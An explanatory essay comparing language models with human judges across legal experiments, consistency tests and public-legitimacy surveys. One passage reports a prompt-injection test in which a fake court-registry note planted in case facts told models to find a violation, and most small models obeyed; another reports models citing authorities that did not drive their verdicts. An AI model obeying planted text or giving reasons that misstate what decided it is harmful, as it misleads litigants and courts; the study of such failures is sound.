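Benefit software applies rules that a programmer has spelled out. A language model can read a statute, earlier decisions and both sides' arguments, and then write a decision. Some courts already use models for parts of this work. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, reports that judges in Shenzhen routinely have a model draft the reasoning for civil judgments. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first judge in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used a model. The judge had used it to summarise the parties' documents.

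To compare models with judges, researchers have given models the case files from experiments in which real judges had taken part.

### The general's appeal

One case file came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general whose army supplied forces that attacked civilians. The tribunal's statute punished anyone who aided and abetted such crimes. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors also had to prove that the general had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

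In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 American federal judges decide this appeal in less than an hour, and varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction because it held that specific direction was unnecessary. Others received one that pointed towards overturning the conviction. The general was either a Croat who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His behaviour after the war had little or no bearing on whether he had aided the crimes.

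*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then gave each of the four versions of the file to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent | General | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
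|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Against conviction | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Against conviction | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction 14 times out of 15, but the sympathetic general's only 9 times out of 16. The precedent made no detectable difference to their decisions. They upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, but this was probably chance. The students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the general's character. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the judges to do the same.

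The judges' results depend on very small groups. The 40% in the table is 4 judges out of 10, and when the precedent was against conviction, the general's character hardly mattered. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger version with 299 judges in seven countries, which again found almost no effect of precedent. They estimated that precedent mattered less than irrelevant facts about the defendant. The judges could consider the precedent but did not have to follow it, so they weren't defying binding law.

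GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, but still did so in 38 of 50 when the precedent was against it.

Posner and Saran also tried six other models, each at two settings of its *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. Most resembled the students, but not all ignored the general's character. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic general at both settings, and GPT-4.1 was more lenient at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting. GPT-4.1 tended to go against the precedent at a temperature of 0.7 but tended to follow it at 1.0.

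Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the clues to the general's character because they had to summarise the longest documents for it. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the clues were in the briefs and the statement of facts, which GPT-4o received in full.

### The crash

*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) uses a car accident case because most judges never hear a war crimes appeal. A woman is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The two friends live in one of these states, and the accident happens in the other. The driver later moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where the woman sues him, and the judge has to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law.

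Wyoming has a rule that judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which judges must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also made either the woman or the driver more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. They divided the resulting eight versions among 61 federal judges.

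In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

| Court and facts | Correct law, according to the designers | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both from Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
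| South Dakota, both from Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges applied the law as the designers defined it in 32 of 61 cases (52%), about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 detectably favoured the more sympathetic person.

Other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly worse than the judges. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state every time, which was correct in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

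### Did the judges dislike the cap?

Twenty-three of 33 judges applied the law when it gave the woman her full damages, but only 9 of 28 did when it capped them. Overall, 31% of the judges applied the cap, although 46% should have.

Posner and Saran think many judges found the cap unjust. The file described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps like this one. Finding the cap unjust would be different from sympathy for a likeable person, because a judge can believe that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann also noticed some bias towards the injured woman, according to the summary they wrote for Lutzi (2023). But Posner and Saran acknowledge that the pattern could still be due to chance.

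They also suggest that the vague standard gave judges cover for avoiding the cap. They point out that the share of judges who applied the cap fell 17 percentage points short of what the law required in South Dakota, but only 8 points short in Wyoming. This comparison is misleading. In both states, 31% of judges applied the cap, and the shortfall was larger in South Dakota only because the cap was the correct answer for a larger share of the judges there. A better comparison is among judges who should have applied the cap. In Wyoming, 3 of 5 did so, compared with 6 of 23 in South Dakota, but five judges are too few to establish much.

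The judges' written reasons suggest that many were confused. In South Dakota, 17 judges refused to apply the cap when the designers thought they should have. Nine of them said that the two friends lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, but the test is where they lived at the time of the accident. Some judges may have made this mistake because it led to a result they wanted, but five others made it in cases where it cost the woman two-thirds of her damages. In Wyoming, by contrast, both judges who avoided the cap openly relied on a public policy exception.

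### Was there one right answer?

The claim that GPT-5 made no errors depends on the designers' reading of South Dakota law. Under the standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. According to an official comment, a state where both parties lived is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. In two cases, South Dakota's supreme court had chosen the law of the parties' shared home state. Klerman and Spamann argued that this had in effect turned the standard into a rule.

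Posner and Saran disagree. The word "likely" allows exceptions, and the two precedents involved injuries or conduct spread over more than one state. One judge in the experiment chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the woman's medical treatment were all there, and thought the friends' shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. That judge made a factual mistake about the driver's past, but a competent lawyer could make the argument.

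If Posner and Saran are right, the law did not settle the South Dakota cases, and many of the judges whom the designers counted as wrong were using discretion they legitimately had. Without those cases, the designers' count is 10 of 13 judges correct and 100 of 100 GPT-5 runs correct. GPT-5 still does better, but the gap is much smaller.

The judges failed to treat like cases alike on either view. South Dakota judges split 16 to 9 when the friends were from Nebraska and 17 to 6 when the friends were from Kansas. Discretion might excuse each decision, but two women with the same injuries would still have received very different sums.

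GPT-5 avoided this, although its 200 answers are not like the answers of 200 judges. The law professor Jonathan Choi has objected that repeated runs of a model do not provide separate opinions. Posner and Saran accept this and compare it to questioning the same person repeatedly. So their result shows that GPT-5's answers are repeatable. That repeatability would lead courts to treat like cases alike only if they all used the same model. If one Wyoming court used GPT-5 and another used GPT-4.1, they would disagree about every version of this case, even though each would be perfectly consistent with itself.

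### Asking the same question twice

Models do not always repeat their own answers either. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments and asked who should win. Even with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model as predictable as possible, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes changed sides when given exactly the same question again. According to Posner and Saran, some models were unstable on up to half of the questions.

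Newer models are very stable on questions with clear answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally scored between 96% and 99% on the admissions test for American law schools, whether they had no special instructions, were told to act as an expert or had to answer in a fixed format. Each question on that test has one correct answer that careful reasoning can find, whereas good lawyers could often argue either side of a dispute that reaches court.

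Language models are somewhat inconsistent even when reading contracts. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models about three points in each of ten contracts, three times under each of four sets of conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different answers in 7 of 90 cases after one change to what it had to write and in what order, and in 5 of 90 after another. But its answers also differed in 6 and 9 of 90 cases when nothing changed, so most of the apparent effect may have been random. It got only 21 of the 30 points right in all twelve attempts, and on some of the others it consistently repeated the same mistake.

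It can be a useful warning when a model gives different answers to the same case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for verdicts on thousands of personal conflicts and then altered details of the stories. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 almost always repeated their verdicts on the unaltered stories. Where a model's verdicts on the same story did vary, its verdict was also more likely to change when a detail changed. A court could therefore run a case through a model many times and send it to a judge if the verdicts differed.

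A court could also ask a model the same question many times and use the majority answer. Suppose a model answers in the tenant's favour 60% of the time in a particular dispute. Two courts that each ask it once about identical disputes will reach different results 48% of the time. If each court takes the majority of 25 answers, they will differ about 26% of the time, and with 101 answers, about 4%.

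### Asking it differently

Taking the majority of a model's answers doesn't help if they depend on the question's wording. Suppose a model favours the tenant 60% of the time when the tenant's lawyer describes the dispute, but only 40% of the time when the landlord's lawyer does. With one answer to each description, the results will differ 52% of the time. With the majority of 101 answers to each, they will differ about 96% of the time. Voting makes the result for each description more repeatable, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which description the model is given. As *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a model can become more stable over repeated questions while becoming less stable over reworded ones.

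In Choi's experiments, language models were highly sensitive to wording and often disagreed with one another. Brandon Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording often produced markedly different answers to questions of interpretation. They also doubted that a model's answers can show what ordinary people mean by a word, because its training text does not represent ordinary language. A student paper described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* similarly concluded that models are less stable than many people assume when used as an "ordinary reader" of legal texts.

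Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models also changed their answers to constitutional questions in response to counterarguments. We would expect a good judge to respond to a strong counterargument, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it would be if the judge accepted the most recent argument regardless of its strength.

Outside law, *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' work. It compared how consistently each model responded when requests were reworded and when they were repeated exactly, which separates the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. Rewording reduced consistency on all four tasks, but by much more on some than others.

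Posner and Saran also tested the car accident case with instructions telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and that someone had deliberately chosen the facts about the parties. It still applied the designers' law every time. That is reassuring about this case, but the briefs stayed the same, whereas in real litigation each side would hire people to find the wording that worked best.

### One judge for every court

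If every court used the same model, disagreement between judges would largely disappear, but everyone would face the same mistakes. In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman raised this worry about automated decisions. They argued that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a serious wrong, because the applicant can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same software, the same arbitrary feature may shut that person out of work altogether.

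The argument applies less directly to trials, because most people go to court rarely and cannot try another court if they lose, but it applies strongly to appeals. If each judge independently got a certain kind of case wrong 20% of the time, a panel of three judges voting by majority would get it wrong about 10% of the time. Three copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and then the appeal would achieve nothing. If Wyoming's courts all used GPT-4.1, they would apply the wrong law to every case like the car accident, both at trial and on appeal.

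Once someone finds a uniform error like GPT-4.1's, the courts can correct it everywhere, which is much easier than correcting 61 judges who are confused in different ways. But the error is harder to find when every court gives the same wrong answer, because there are no conflicting rulings for lawyers to notice and ask a higher court to settle.

If every court used the same model, people would also have a strong reason to try to manipulate it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this kind of manipulation by adding a fake note from the court registry to the facts of human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five fairly small models followed the note in 73% to 96% of cases. Larger models may be harder to manipulate, but a method that worked in one court would probably work in all of them.

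### Is perfect obedience good judging?

Posner and Saran describe GPT-5 as perfectly formalist, but they don't conclude that it would make a good judge. On the realist view, judges are right to depart from formal law when it would produce an unjust or absurd result, and doing so helps the public accept the courts, so a judge who never did this would lack an important skill.

The researchers tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges in the general's appeal. When they told it to consider sympathy, it usually mentioned the general's good works and dismissed them. When they told it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction as before and added that the law was good policy. The general's character affected its answer only when they asked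 it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar would, instead of acting as a judge.

Posner and Saran suspect that models learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law, from opinions in which judges describe their work that way. They also find it hard to see GPT-4o as a better judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students, and few people would prefer students as judges.

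This argument is weaker than it looks, because students can be better than judges at one part of the job without being better judges overall. They may be better at following a precedent without being distracted by the defendant's personality, since they have recently practised this for exams and judges may have become careless. Experienced judges are also valuable for things the experiment did not measure, such as questioning witnesses.

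The results don't look much like wisdom either. Some judges spared the injured woman from the cap and others applied it, so whichever decision was right, some of them were wrong. Anyone who praises judges for departing from the law in the interests of justice still has to explain why other judges with the same file did not.

The realists are right that someone must be able to challenge a bad law. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Other people could criticise the court's legal reason, and its decision applied to every later victim. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly refused to apply the cap mentioned it, so even if some of them had acted out of a sense of justice, nobody could have appealed against that reason or followed it.

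A judge may also subvert a law for reasons that other people would reject. Under New York law, judges are supposed to base bail decisions on the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a statistical model could reduce jailing there by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered how serious the crime was, although the law was meant to stop them from doing so.

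Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide some low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, and letting human judges review the results. In an earlier piece, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), they argued that AI should support judges instead of reproducing everything they do. Letting AI decide mechanical disputes fits the evidence fairly well, since models are most reliable where the answer is clear. But someone must decide in advance which disputes are mechanical, and the South Dakota case shows that lawyers can disagree about whether a dispute is.

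### Rules for the models themselves

Developers also use written principles in training, such as "be helpful" and "avoid causing harm", to shape how models behave. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues argue that such principles raise the same problems of interpretation as statutes.

Suppose that a principle forbids a model to help anyone deceive another person, and a user wants a cover story for a surprise party. The request seems to fall under the principle's wording but probably not its purpose. Two models, or the same model on two occasions, might interpret the principle differently. When judges disagree about a statute, an appeal court can settle the question in public and give reasons. The usual methods of training a model include nothing comparable, as He and colleagues point out.

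Researchers borrowed two remedies from law. One was to rewrite ambiguous principles until different interpreters agreed more about how to apply them, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. The other was to give the interpreters rules for reading the principles, as canons of interpretation guide judges. Both increased agreement in tests on thousands of scenarios from real conversations with chatbots.

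This should make models more predictable, but it has the same limits as legal rules. A more precise principle will be over-inclusive or under-inclusive somewhere, and interpreters can agree on a bad reading. Interpretive canons can also conflict, as Llewellyn showed for statutes.

### The duty to give reasons

Courts normally have to explain their decisions so that the loser can understand the result and appeal. Sargeant describes interviews with 20 German judges, who thought this duty put constitutional limits on the use of opaque software. A language model can easily write an explanation, and Posner and Saran thought all of GPT-5's opinions on the car accident were clear and accurate. But an explanation can be accurate about the law without revealing what produced the decision.

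*Cited but Not Consulted* changed the legal authority that a model had to apply and checked whether its verdict changed. Among six small models, the verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases. Some of those changes may have been due to chance or wording, since rephrasing the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. These models often cited an authority that made little difference to the result. GPT-5 seems to have done much better in the car accident case, where its answer switched every time the applicable law did.

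Judges' reasons can be misleading too. None of the judges in the general's appeal mentioned his character, although it apparently influenced many of them. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite of what they had decided, which never happened with GPT-4o. Models are also easier to test, because researchers can run the same case again with a different precedent or a less likeable defendant, whereas a judge cannot forget a case after deciding it.

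This is a good argument for testing models, but writing reasons does more than explain what caused a decision. A judge who has to write them may discover that the decision can't be justified. The Shenzhen courts may be losing some of this benefit. According to a field study that Sargeant reviews, judges there reach a decision, then the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. The researchers, John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, warned that the model may select arguments that support the judge's first impression and so reinforce a mistake.

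### What people think of machine judges

People may reject a decision even if it is consistent and well reasoned. Sargeant's review describes two British experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues about welfare benefit appeals. In both, a human judge made the decision. In one experiment, 1,186 people read about a tribunal in which the judge either worked as usual or had AI summarise the case documents. Of those who read about the AI, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of the others. In the other experiment, agreement fell from 23.3% to 14.5% when AI recorded and summarised the hearing. Many participants saw the AI as a shortcut and doubted that the judge would consider the case carefully.

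People do not react like this everywhere. In a survey of 2,246 Kenyans, Brian Flanagan and colleagues found that respondents considered a judge's decision just as legitimate whether the legal analysis came from an AI clerk or a human one. Sargeant suggests that the difference may come from how much people already trust their courts or how the researchers described the AI.

Some evidence suggests that trust in existing courts affects whether people accept AI in judging. In an American survey of 1,800 people, participants preferred judges who used no AI and were most critical of judges who relied on it entirely. Black participants rated legitimacy somewhat higher overall than white and Hispanic participants, and the researchers thought some people might see AI as a correction for human bias. In a German experiment, members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after reading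 about unequal sentences, but judges, who already knew about the inequality, did not.

People's willingness to act on legal advice also depends on whether they know its source. In experiments by Eike Schneiders and colleagues, British participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. The difference disappeared when they knew the source. The model's advice was more complex and often sounded more confident, but neither is a good reason to trust it.

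These findings don't settle whether machine decisions are fair, because people may distrust an accurate system or trust a persuasive one that is wrong. But a claimant who feels that nobody has listened has a reasonable complaint about the procedure, even when the result is correct. Most of these studies also asked about imaginary cases, whereas someone who has waited a year for a benefits appeal might accept an AI summary if it meant an earlier hearing. Sargeant found no British study of people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, only seven of the 45 AI tools in the review had any publicly available evaluation.
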